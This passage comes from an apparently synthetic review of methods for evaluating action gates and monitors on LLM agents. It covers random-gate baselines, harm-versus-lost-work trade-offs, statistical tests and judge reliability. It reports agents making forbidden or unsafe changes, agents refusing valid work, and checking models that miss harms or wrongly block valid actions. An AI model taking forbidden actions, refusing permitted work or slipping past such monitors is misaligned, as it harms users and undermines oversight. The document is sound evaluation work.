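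| Prompt | Share in stocks | Drawdown | Return in 2022 | Return in 2020 | Part of return due to stock choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four risk rules | −28.1 | −8.0 | +12.6 | −25.5 | −3.4 |
| 30% cash floor | −36.7 | −12.7 | +11.9 | −21.4 | −1.5 |
| 50% cash floor | −49.6 | −18.4 | +24.3 | −24.8 | −0.5 |

Both the rules and the floors helped in the falling market of 2022 and hurt in 2020, when prices rebounded after a crash. Wang concludes that the rules changed how much the agent invested but not what it bought. With only six pairs of runs per prompt, the study could not detect a change in overall return for any prompt, so the evidence that the rules reduced activity is stronger than the evidence that they did not improve the agent's choices.

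### Screening for the worst trades

A gate is most useful on a losing agent if it can find the few trades that cause most of the losses. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe agents that their company runs for users, mostly with simulated money at live prices. The agents lost $217,000 in about seven weeks. Of 6,400 closed positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, which means the exchange closed them because losses had nearly used up the collateral. These liquidations accounted for 74% of the gross loss.

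Barton and colleagues tested two checks on past orders, each allowed to flag 10% of the positions. The first used 25 ordinary features and caught 57 of the 205 liquidations. The second also used a small language model's internal representation of the order and caught 71. Flagging positions at random would catch about 20 or 21, and a perfect check would catch all 205, so the two checks are 20% and 27% of the way from random to perfect. Barton and colleagues call this result provisional, and they did not use the checks to block live orders.

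A much cruder rule might do better by blocking every agent that followed price momentum and had the highest setting for trading frequency. In the same data, this group made up about 11% of the book, and blocking it would have caught 128 of the 205 liquidations (62%). But the researchers found the group by looking at these same liquidations, so the rule would need a test on new data.

### When a random gate misleads

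Rare disasters make a random gate's results vary widely between trials. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 999 are worth +1 and one is worth −5,000. Blocking 100 at random improves the result by about 400 on average. But in nine trials out of ten, the random gate misses the disaster, blocks 100 useful actions and makes the result 100 worse. An experimenter who ran it only a few times would probably conclude that random blocking hurts, and would give the real gate too much credit for choosing well. If the actions are independent, calculating the random gate's average from the ungated results is safer than running it. This does not help if the ungated runs contain no disaster.

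Linked actions can make a random gate far worse than the formula predicts. In the earlier file example, copying the files and then deleting the originals is worth +3, but deleting them without a copy is worth −100. A gate that blocks each action independently with 30% probability will block the copy but allow the deletion in 21% of cases. If the agent always proposes both steps, the average result is −19.7, compared with +2.1 from the formula. Almost any real gate would look skilful by comparison. The random gate should block or allow both steps together, which gives +2.1.

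If a block makes the agent replan, a random gate does more than reduce activity. In the JevAct experiment, flagging changes at random helped gpt-oss-120b as much as the real gate did. The (1 − b) formula could not have predicted this, because the agent also got a chance to reconsider each flagged change.

Replanning also makes it harder to match the blocking rates. If an agent proposes the same action three times and the random gate has an independent 30% chance of blocking each proposal, the gate blocks all three only 2.7% of the time. A rule-based gate that forbids the action would block it every time. To make the two comparable, the random gate should repeat its first decision whenever the agent repeats a proposal, and the experimenter should match the share of distinct actions blocked.

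The random gate should also choose among the same kinds of action as the real one. Most of an airline agent's calls may only look up records, and blocking those at random would be a poor comparison for a gate that checks cancellations. Wang avoids a similar problem by using random stocks from the same sector, traded on the same day. For an airline gate, the equivalent is to block as many cancellations and as many baggage changes as the real gate does, but choose them at random within each type.

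## Weighing harm prevented against work lost

Even a gate that performs much better than chance blocks some good actions, so someone has to decide how much lost work a prevented harm is worth. Many evaluations report separate scores for safety and usefulness, which avoids that decision.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. The gate blocks 80% of the harmful actions and 10% of the good ones.

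| Arm | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 0 of 50 (0%) | 950 of 950 (100%) |
| Gated | 40 of 50 (80%) | 855 of 950 (90%) |
| Nothing | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 950 (0%) |

Doing nothing has the best safety score, the ungated agent has the best usefulness score, and the gated agent comes second on both. The two scores therefore don't rank the arms. (The pattern has exceptions. Doing nothing is perfectly safe only where inaction does no harm, unlike in an outage, and an ungated agent can complete less work than a gated one, as gpt-4o-mini did on the airline tasks.)

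### Break-even costs

Ranking the arms requires a common scale. Let a good action be worth 1 and a harmful one cost h. If the actions are independent, so that a blocked action is worth nothing, the net values are

ungated: 950 − 50h

gated: 855 − 10h

nothing: 0

Suppose one harmful action does h times as much harm as one good action does good. The gate stops 40 harmful actions but loses 95 good ones, so it is worthwhile if 40h is greater than 95, or h is greater than 2.375. The ungated agent takes 950 good actions and 50 harmful ones, so it beats doing nothing if h is below 950/50 = 19. The gated agent takes 855 good actions and 10 harmful ones, which raises that limit to 855/10 = 85.5.

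| Cost of a harmful action (h) | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below 2.375 | Ungated, gated, nothing |
| 2.375 to 19 | Gated, ungated, nothing |
| 19 to 85.5 | Gated, nothing, ungated |
| Above 85.5 | Nothing, gated, ungated |

Suppose each good action saves an office worker one minute. If a harmful action takes two minutes to undo, the company should run the agent without the gate. If it takes an hour, the company should run the agent with the gate. If it takes two hours, the company should not run the agent, even though the gate would save 4,705 minutes compared with running the agent ungated.

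Of the gate's 135 blocks, 95 (70%) are false. The gated agent is still the best option across a wide range of relative weights for harm and lost work, so a high share of false blocks is not enough reason to remove a gate.

The same steps work for other numbers. If a share q of the proposals is harmful, and the gate blocks a share s of the harmful actions and a share f of the good ones, the gated agent is the best option when

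f(1 − q) / (s × q) < h < (1 − f)(1 − q) / ((1 − s) × q).

Some value of h satisfies this whenever s is greater than f, so any gate that blocks harmful actions at a higher rate than good ones is the best option for some value of h. Showing that a gate is worthwhile at one chosen value therefore proves little, and the width of the range is more informative. In the example, the upper limit is 36 times the lower one. This ratio depends only on s and f, because changing the share of harmful proposals multiplies both limits by the same factor. If only 5 of the 1,000 proposals were harmful, the range would run from about 25 to about 896, so a safer agent needs the same gate only if its rare mistakes do more harm.

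Under the formula, halving the false blocks would lower the bottom of the range from 2.375 to about 1.2 but raise the top only from 85.5 to about 90. Halving the misses would double the top to 171 and barely change the bottom.

Averaging the two scores still assigns a weight to harm. Doing nothing and the ungated agent both average 50%, and the gated agent averages 85%. Giving the two percentages equal weight makes the 50 harmful actions together count as much as the 950 good ones, so h, the weight of one harmful action relative to one good one, is 19. If only 5 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, h would be 199. The weight should depend on how bad the harm is, but averaging makes it depend on the mix of test tasks.

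### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers face the same choice when a test decides which patients to treat. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method that has since become common for comparing a test with two simpler policies, treating everyone and treating no one. It uses a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

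N is the number of patients. A true positive is a patient with the disease whom the test selects for treatment, and a false positive is a healthy patient whom it selects. The threshold probability p is the lowest risk of disease at which treatment would be worthwhile.

The last factor converts unnecessary treatments into the same unit as useful ones. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives it from P, the gain from treating a sick patient, and L, the loss from treating a healthy one. At the treatment threshold, where the patient's probability of being sick is p, the expected gain p × P equals the expected loss (1 − p) × L, so p / (1 − p) = L / P.

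For a gate, allowing an action corresponds to treating a patient.

| Decision curve analysis | Gate |
|---|---|
| Patient who would gain from treatment | Good action |
| Patient whom treatment would only harm | Harmful action |
| True positive | Good action that the gate allows |
| False positive | Miss |
| p / (1 − p) | h |
| Treat everyone | Ungated agent |
| Treat no one | Null policy |

With the numbers from the example, the gated agent's net value per proposed action is (855 − 10h) / 1,000. Solving for p gives a threshold of h / (1 + h), so if a harmful action is nine times as bad as a good one is good, the gate should allow an action only when it has a more than 90% chance of being good.

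Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, work through an invented study of 100 men who might have prostate cancer. A biopsy of every man would find 25 dangerous cancers and put 75 men through the procedure for nothing. A new blood marker would send 72 men for a biopsy, which would find 22 of the cancers with 50 unnecessary biopsies. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%, so each unnecessary biopsy counts as one ninth of a cancer found:

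biopsy everyone: 25 − 75/9 = 16.7

use the marker: 22 − 50/9 = 16.4

For this doctor, using the marker is slightly worse than biopsying everyone. At a threshold of 20%, an unnecessary biopsy counts a quarter as much as a cancer found, and the marker has a net benefit of 9.5, compared with 6.25 for biopsying everyone. Setting the net benefits equal gives three ranges of thresholds, like those for the gate. Biopsying everyone is best below about 11%, the marker is best from there to about 31%, and doing no biopsies is best above that. A decision curve plots these net benefits at every threshold.

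*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) points out that a test has to beat both treating everyone and treating no one to justify its use. It cites a prostate model that did worse than a biopsy for every man at elevated risk, because the model underestimated the risk of cancer. A gate can fail in the same way and do worse than the ungated agent. In *Machine Learning Stratification of Periodontal and Cerebrovascular Disease Status*, the model generally beat treating everyone but had little advantage over treating no one at several thresholds. Similarly, a gate can improve an agent that is still hardly better than doing nothing.

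The formula can also treat blocking as the intervention, so that the ungated agent has a value of zero. For the 1,000 actions, multiplying the result by h then gives the gate effect, 40h − 95. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that reversing the roles this way changes the size of the differences between options but not which is best.

Some practices from medicine would help in studies of gates. To find h, a researcher can ask how many good actions the operator would give up to prevent one harmful action. Vickers and colleagues advise choosing a reasonable range for the threshold before checking which test performs best within it. In the prostate example, a urologist rules out thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. The urologist also cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%.

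They also subtract the burden of the test. If each check by the gate were as bad as losing 0.05 of a good action, 1,000 checks would be as bad as losing 50 good actions, and the gated agent's range would shrink from 2.375–85.5 to about 3.6–80.5. This burden may be small in practice. The guardrails in *AgentGuard* raised the average cost of a run from $0.158 to $0.162.

### How agent studies score the trade

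Those guardrails are written instructions that the agent reads before acting. Unlike a gate, they do not intercept tool calls, but they involve the same trade-off. Each task contained legitimate work and one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Three reviewers sorted the 300 guarded runs by what the guardrails had changed.

| Category | Effect of the guardrails | Runs |
|---|---|---|
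| Beneficial | Prevented abnormal behaviour, no harmless work lost | 100 |
| Beneficial | Prevented abnormal behaviour, some harmless work lost | 29 |
| Neutral | No effect | 139 |
| Adverse | Harmless work lost | 25 |
| Adverse | Caused abnormal behaviour | 6 |
| Adverse | Both | 1 |

Harmless work was lost in 55 runs, but 29 of them count as beneficial because the classification gives preventing abnormal behaviour more weight than the lost work. A reader who gave the lost work more weight would count 100 beneficial and 61 adverse runs.

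The study has an ungated arm but no null arm. An agent that never acts should have no abnormal runs and complete no work, so we can add that arm by assumption. In the ungated arm, the agent completed all the harmless work in 147 of 300 runs and behaved abnormally in 207. With the guardrails, these counts were 126 and 80. If a run with all the harmless work done is worth 1 and abnormal behaviour costs h, the net values are

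ungated: 147 − 207h

guarded: 126 − 80h

The ungated agent is best if h is below 0.17, the guarded agent is best from there to 1.58, and doing nothing is best above that. Between 0.71 and 1.58, the agent is worth running only with the guardrails. The case for adding the guardrails is therefore strong, and much stronger than the case for running the agent on these tasks at all. In ordinary work, with fewer planted problems, all these limits would probably be higher. A single h is also crude, because abnormal behaviour ranges from an unsupported claim in a report to an unsafe command.

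Completed work fell by 21 runs, from 147 to 126, far fewer than the 55 losses the reviewers identified, possibly because the guardrails helped the agent finish work in other runs, a benefit the sorting has no category for. The reviewers could also see which runs had guardrails, which may have influenced their judgments.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) measures safety and usefulness separately. Its protocol has 120 hazardous scenarios, in which the agent should pause, and 24 safe ones, in which it should go ahead. In one hazardous scenario, a user asks for a $500 bonus for Sarah, but the company has two employees with that name. The safety rate is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent or gate stops, and the usability rate is the share of safe scenarios in which the agent completes the task without unnecessary questions. The protocol also measures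 the share of stops in which the agent or gate says what is missing.

The comparison covers an agent with no safety policy, one with cautious instructions, and one with a gate that checks whether details are missing, what state the system is in and whether the user has given approval. The table gives safety and usability rates for three of the seven models.

| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Gate |
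|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

The comparison has no do-nothing arm, but an agent that refused everything would score 100% for safety and 0% for usability. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call such an agent broken, so they want both rates reported together.

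The prompts differ between the arms, so the comparison does not isolate the gate's effect. The agent with no policy was told not to delay, and the gated agent was told not to ask again for approval the user had already given. A gate that only blocks cannot make an agent complete more safe requests, so the instruction about approval probably accounts for much of GPT-4o's rise in usability from 4.2% to 91.7%.

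GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on both rates with the gate than with no policy, so h does not affect the choice between those two arms for them. It does for Llama, which stopped in 44 more of the 120 hazardous scenarios with the gate but completed 4 fewer of the 24 safe ones. If each scenario counts once, the gate is worthwhile when h is above 4/44, or about 0.09. But five sixths of these scenarios are hazardous, which is unlikely in normal use. The break-even h would be about 8.6 if 5% of requests were hazardous, and 45 if 1% were. Choosing between the two arms for Llama therefore requires knowing how often hazardous requests occur as well as h.

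The safety rate may also count some scenarios as misses even though no damage was done. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the hazardous scenarios that the gate did not stop to agents that refused on their own, without calling a tool.

In *OSGUARD*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) found that a gate reduced harm without reducing the number of tasks completed safely. They added traps to 45 desktop tasks. For example, an agent that had to clear a user's YouTube history could also delete the rest of the browsing history by mistake. The ungated agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the gate, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the gate ended the other two runs. The safe total stayed the same because the gate led the agent to complete one previously unsafe task safely but also stopped one safe run.

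If a safe completion scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −h, the gated agent does better than the ungated one at any positive h. The gated agent does better than doing nothing only if h is below 28/15 (about 1.9), and the ungated agent only if h is below 28/17 (about 1.6). If an unsafe completion is twice as bad as a safe one is good, both agents do worse than doing nothing on tasks like these. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan did not include a do-nothing arm, so its score is again assumed to be zero.

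### Harms that should have no price

Some people would reject this calculation and say that a hospital should forbid its agent from sending a patient's records to a stranger, instead of weighing that harm against the work saved. With any finite h, enough small benefits outweigh a serious harm. If h were 10,000, saving one minute for each of 10,001 people would justify one leak. The patient never agreed to that exchange and may gain nothing from it.

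One reply is to set a hard limit on harmful actions and compare values only among the arms that meet it. If the limit is 20 per 1,000 proposals, the ungated agent in the example fails with 50. The gated agent passes with 10, and it does more work than the null policy. But only the null policy meets a limit of zero, and in an outage, where inaction also does harm, there may be no arm that meets it. It is also odd that, under a limit of 20, an arm with 19 harmful actions passes just as an arm with one does, while an arm with 21 fails.

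Banning particular actions is more practical than banning outcomes. The hospital could remove the tool that sends records outside, or have a fixed rule block every call to it, and then compare the arms on the remaining work. A gate can enforce such a ban, as Zhang and colleagues' full gate did on the airline tasks, but only for harms that a program can recognise in advance.

Another reply is to report the results over a range of h. Vickers and colleagues do this to answer the complaint that their exchange rate is subjective. If the doctor would do 20 biopsies rather than 10 to find one cancer, a biopsy for everyone still beats the marker, by 21.1 to 19.4. For the 1,000 actions, a report could give the break-even values of 2.375, 19 and 85.5 and let readers apply their own h. Readers who think no amount of work could justify the harm can look at the highest values of h, where the arm with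 the fewest harmful actions always wins.

Weighing harm prevented against work lost will not satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to trade one for the other at any exchange rate. However, people who would never trade away a life still drive to work, which carries a small risk of killing someone. The case for a ban therefore seems strongest for harmful actions that the operator can identify beforehand, and weaker for the small chance that a gate misses something. A sensible approach is to ban those identifiable actions outright and report the remaining errors over a range of h.

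### Who bears the harm and who bears the delay

In the prostate example, the same man would face either the unnecessary biopsy or the undetected cancer, so a single exchange rate can reflect his preferences. With an agent, the harm and the lost work often affect different people.

Suppose that each harmful action causes a loss of 30, of which 2 falls on the company and 28 on its customers, while the company gets all the value of the good actions. If the company counts only its own losses, h is 2, and the agent is worth 850 ungated and 835 gated. The company therefore gains 15 by switching the gate off, but its customers lose 1,120 from the 40 additional harmful actions. If everyone's losses are counted, h is 30, and the agent is worth −550 ungated and 555 gated.

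Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian expect companies to make this mistake even when they don't mean to shift harm onto others. A company notices delays at once, but the damage from an unauthorised action may appear much later, affect several parties and be hard to trace to the agent. Teams that track only completed tasks and speed will therefore tend to set h too low.

The opposite can happen with refunds. If the agent pays a refund it should have refused, the company loses money. If the gate blocks a valid refund, the customer waits or gives up, which may cost the company little. Even refusing every refund can then look attractive to the company. Reporting the break-even costs separately for the company and its customers would show when the gate or the null policy looks good only because someone else bears the losses.

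## Pairing, repetition and scoring

Running every task several times in each arm gives an estimate of the gate's effect. The precision of that estimate usually depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of runs per task.

### Why 250 runs are not 250 results

Five runs of each of 50 tasks give an arm 250 results, but they contain less information than 250 independent results would. An agent that has failed a task four times will probably fail it again, so the fifth run adds little information.

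Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. An arm's average then varies for two reasons, the choice of tasks and chance within each run. For n tasks with T runs each,

variance of the average = B/n + W/(n × T),

where B is the variance between the tasks' true success rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. The within-task correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Using ρ, the formula becomes

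variance of the average = (B + W)/(n × T) × [1 + (T − 1) × ρ].

The part before the brackets is the variance of n × T independent results. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which repeating tasks increases that variance. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 250 runs give the same precision as about 250/3 ≈ 83 independent results.

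A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two agents 64 times on each GAIA question and found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the agent and the difficulty. Five runs on each of 50 tasks would be equivalent to 113 independent results at the lowest of these correlations and 61 at the highest. For a fixed number of runs, more tasks are therefore better than more repetitions, as the table shows for a correlation of 0.5.

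| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 83 |
| 50 | 15 | 750 | 94 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 |

Repeating these 50 tasks, however many times, cannot give more information than 100 independent results would. This helps explain why Reddy and colleagues' larger replication did not narrow their interval.

Ignoring the design effect makes a score look more precise than it is. For a success rate of 40%, treating all 250 runs as independent gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, which is 42% smaller than the 5.4 points obtained after accounting for the design effect. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, though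 repeated tasks may not be the only cause.

Setting the model's temperature to zero is a poor way to reduce the noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on true-or-false questions ranges evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions no longer helps.

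### Taking differences by task

The design effect of 3 applies to a single arm's score. The gate effect is the difference between two arms' scores, and some of the variation between tasks cancels out because a hard task is usually hard with or without the gate.

Suppose that both arms succeed in about half of their runs, with 50 tasks, five runs per task and a within-task correlation of 0.5. Comparing only the two averages gives a standard error of 7.7 percentage points for the gate effect. Taking differences by task reduces it to 4.5 points if the tasks' success rates in the two arms have a correlation of 0.8, and to 3.2 points if the gate changes every task's success rate by the same amount. The standard error is unlikely to be that low in practice, because real gates change the success rates of a few tasks a lot and leave most alone.

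If the simulation is frozen, a null policy that always acts the same way needs only one run per task, and its score on those tasks is exact. But another 50 airline tasks might include more or fewer that call for a refusal, so the null policy's 38% (19 of the original 50) has a standard error of about 7 points as an estimate for airline tasks in general.

Pairing can make the interval for net value wider. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on the 31 tasks that require work, but only 40% on the 19 where it should refuse. The agent does worst where the null policy does best, so the difference between their scores varies more from task to task than it would if the scores were unrelated. The agent's net value is 27 points, and the correct standard error, paired by task, is 10.0. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives 7.9, which is too small.

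### An interval and a test

The task-level bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain:

1. For each task, subtract the ungated arm's success rate from the gated arm's.
2. Draw 50 of the 50 differences at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the 50 drawn differences.
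4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The draw picks whole tasks, so all runs of a task stay together. Drawing individual runs would repeat the mistake of treating the 250 results as independent. If a benchmark contains several variants of the same task, the variants should also stay together.

The sign-flip permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gate effect at least as large as the observed one. If the gate made no difference, the labels "gated" and "ungated" would be interchangeable on each task, so a difference of +3 successes would be as likely as −3. The test therefore flips the signs of the task differences at random many times. The p-value is the share of these repetitions in which the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

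Suppose each arm runs six tasks five times each, and the gated arm's successes minus the ungated arm's are +3, +2, +1, 0, 0 and −1. The total is +5 out of 30 runs, a gain of 17 percentage points. The four non-zero differences have 16 possible combinations of signs, and six of them give a total of at least +5 or at most −5. The p-value is 6/16 = 0.375, so chance could easily explain the gain.

This test can reach the usual 5% threshold only if at least six tasks show a difference. If five tasks differ and all improve, the p-value is 2/32, or 6.3%. With six, it is 2/64, or 3.1%. If a gate fires on only four tasks, those tasks alone can't produce a significant result, however well the gate works on them.

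*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired analysis to several models, which would allow a single test of whether any of the three arms differs from the others. With two arms, this test is equivalent to an ordinary paired t-test. Testing the gate effect and net value separately is more useful for evaluating gates, since the overall test could be positive only because both agents differ greatly from doing nothing.

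### Harms that never appear

Suppose the gated arm has no harmful actions in 300 independent runs. If the true chance of harm per run is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

If no harms occur in 300 runs, the upper 95% bound on the harm rate is about 1%. For other numbers of runs, 3 divided by the number of runs approximates the bound. If the 300 runs are five repetitions of 60 tasks and whether a harm occurs depends entirely on the task, there are only 60 independent results and the bound rises to about 5%.

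Showing that the gate removed the harm also requires enough harms in the ungated arm. If the ungated arm had two harms in 300 runs and the gated arm had none, the gate may have had no effect. Two harms that were equally likely to occur in either arm would both occur in the ungated arm a quarter of the time. As in the sign-flip test, if the gated arm has no harms, the ungated arm must have at least six before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

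If a disaster happens once in 10,000 runs, the ungated arm would need about 60,000 runs to produce six. A developer can instead give the gate prepared harmful calls and count how many it fails to block. For a gate made of fixed rules, this is often better evidence than a series of runs without a disaster. But it does not measure the gate effect, which also depends on how often the agent would make such calls.

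### Four gate conditions in 2,160 runs

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Sungbin Im tested gates with most of these methods, on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, which makes 2,160 runs. Each condition adds something to the one before:

- No gates.
- Verification: a checking model reviews each proposed change to the database, but its objections are only recorded and the change goes ahead.
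- Correction: the agent receives the objection and may revise the change up to twice, after which the last version goes ahead.
- Safe termination: if the revised change still fails the check, the software blocks it and ends the run.

Only the last condition can stop a change for good, and it ended just 15 runs.

The gates sit in a wrapper around the benchmark's own agent, so Im first checked whether the wrapper itself affected the scores. On the 50 airline tasks, the mean score was 0.36 both for the original agent and for the wrapped agent with all gates off. Each agent succeeded on seven tasks that the other failed. With 14 of 50 results changing, the difference between the means has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the check is useful but could have missed a moderate effect of the wrapper.

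Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 runs, or 11.1%. A change counts as forbidden if the task's reference solution contains no changes. Resampling whole tasks gives an interval of 6.1% to 16.5%, about twice as wide as it would be for 540 independent runs. Forbidden changes occurred in 58 of the 300 airline runs but only 2 of the 240 retail runs, so even a perfect gate could not have shown a convincing reduction in retail.

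Im compared the no-gate condition with safe termination on whether the agent made a forbidden change and whether it made the right decision. The right decision was to change the database when the task called for a change and leave it alone otherwise. For each measure, the table counts the pairs of runs in which only one condition had that outcome, with p-values from the sign-flip test.

| Tasks and agent | Forbidden change: only ungated / only gated | p | Right decision: only ungated / only gated | p |
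|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4.1 | 9 / 9 | 1.000 | 21 / 14 | 0.353 |
| Airline, GPT-4.1 mini | 11 / 4 | 0.121 | 21 / 20 | 1.000 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 | 1 / 0 | 1.000 | 17 / 4 | 0.030 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 / 2 | 0.497 | 19 / 10 | 0.150 |

These counts imply that forbidden changes fell only from 60 to 54. But the result with the smallest p-value, 0.030, suggests that the gates made GPT-4.1's decisions on retail tasks worse.

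But with eight independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 34%. Holm's correction accounts for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplying the smallest by eight, the next by seven and so on. It also keeps each adjusted value from falling below the one before it or rising above 1. The 0.030 becomes 0.24 and the 0.121 becomes about 0.85, so none of the eight results is significant. The gates could still have had a moderate effect that the experiment missed.

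#### What the checking model could not see

The records of individual runs suggest that the gates did badly on retail tasks because the checking model did not receive the full conversation. It received the last 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each, or only the last eight if the total was more than 6,000 characters. The 800-character limit removed more in retail, where 59.4% of tool results exceeded it, compared with 27.5% in the airline domain.

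In one retail run, the agent proposed a valid change to an order. The order's status, which showed that the change was allowed, began at character 950 of the tool's result and so was missing from the checking model's input. The checking model rejected the proposal five times, and the software blocked the change and ended the run. In another run, the input lacked the customer's identity check, and the agent gave up on a valid cancellation and return after three rejections.

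Im confirmed the defect in these two runs but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains, or repair the gates and run them again. The result therefore applies to these particular gates, and a checking model given the whole conversation might do better. Recording a gate's exact input each time it fires is also useful, since the fault would not have been apparent from the scores alone.

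### How a scorer can hide or create a gate effect

A company with real customers has no reference solutions, so it may use a language model to judge from each conversation whether the agent did well. Im tested GPT-4.1 mini as this kind of judge on all 2,160 runs. It gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark failed.

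Two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the scores and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on whether it had the policy and the full conversation. A simple rule-based check caught all 11 without calling a model, by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one happened.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the judge. The rule-based check uses the benchmark's record of which tasks call for a change, and a forbidden change is defined as one that the record does not call for, so the check was almost certain to detect them all. It also doesn't test whether an expected change was the right one. It caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which the annotators found a wrong decision about changing the database. The judge's failure on the 11 forbidden changes is still serious, because these are the errors that the gates are supposed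 to prevent.

A scorer like this can hide most of a gate's effect. Suppose it fails a share d of the runs with a forbidden change and a share a of the correct runs, and that these shares are the same in both arms. If every run is one or the other, then

measured reduction = (d − a) × true reduction.

The next table applies this formula to the labelled runs, with judges who see the full conversations, assuming that a gate reduces the share of runs with forbidden changes from 20% to 5%.

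| Scorer | Forbidden changes failed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) | Measured reduction, if the true one is 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 1 | 1 | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 5 | 11 | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 11 | 40 | 4.1 points |
| Rule-based check | 11 | 2 | 14.5 points |

Once it had the policy, the stronger judge caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the correct runs, so it would measure the gate's effect hardly any better. These figures are rough because there were only 11 forbidden changes.

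A scorer can also create an apparent effect if its errors differ between the arms. Suppose that 10% of runs in both arms contain a forbidden change and the judge passes all of these runs. It also wrongly fails 20% of the correct runs in the ungated arm, but only 10% in the gated arm, where a visible message about the rules makes it more likely to pass them. The gate would appear to raise the success rate by 9 points even though it prevented no forbidden changes. Im reduced this risk by leaving rejected proposals out of the conversation that the judge read.

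A judge can also miss false blocks. The judge passed both retail runs in which the gate wrongly stopped valid work, because the conversations were polite. An experimenter who has to use a judge should therefore compare its verdicts with human labels separately for each arm, and the labelled runs should include both forbidden changes and false blocks.

### Placebos and new tasks

Giampieri (2026) ran a placebo test in *Cortex* that would also suit gates. Cortex is a tool that decides whether to give a coding agent a written instruction by running the agent on the same tasks with and without that instruction. Giampieri gave it 29 instructions whose value he already knew, including 20 placebos with plausible but irrelevant advice. In the first round, ten of the 29 appeared to raise the agent's success rate although the agent had never opened them. Nine of those gains came from a single run of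 a single task.

Cortex rejected all ten because it also records whether the agent used each instruction. A record of each time a gate fired can expose false gains in the same way.

Giampieri also measured one unchanged set of instructions twice, in separate batches. The two success rates differed by 3.3 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 7.3. An experimenter can likewise run the ungated arm in two separate batches to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.

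Testing on new tasks matters because developers often design a gate around the failures they have seen. The instructions that Cortex kept raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 78.8 points on the tasks used to develop them and by 55.0 points on new ones. The improvement was smaller on the new tasks mostly because the agent without instructions did better on them, passing 21.5% of runs compared with 6.4% on the old tasks. With the instructions, the agent's success rate was only 8.7 points lower on the new tasks.

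One of the four sets of instructions failed more clearly. Its rules about handling money loaded only when the agent read certain files. They had passed Cortex's tests, but they never loaded in 30 runs on the new money tasks, and the success rate stayed at 26.7%. A gate whose conditions are too narrow could fail in the same way, working on every task its developer tried but never firing on the next ones.

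Even the 55.0 points depend on how Giampieri chose the tasks. Before the experiment, if the agent already solved a task, he redesigned the task until the agent broke one of the project's rules. With Claude Sonnet 5, which mostly followed those rules already, one set of instructions added 5.6 points instead of 66.7. Hand-picking tasks also inflates the measured effects of gates. Reddy and colleagues' gates looked more than twice as effective on eight hand-picked airline tasks as on all 50.

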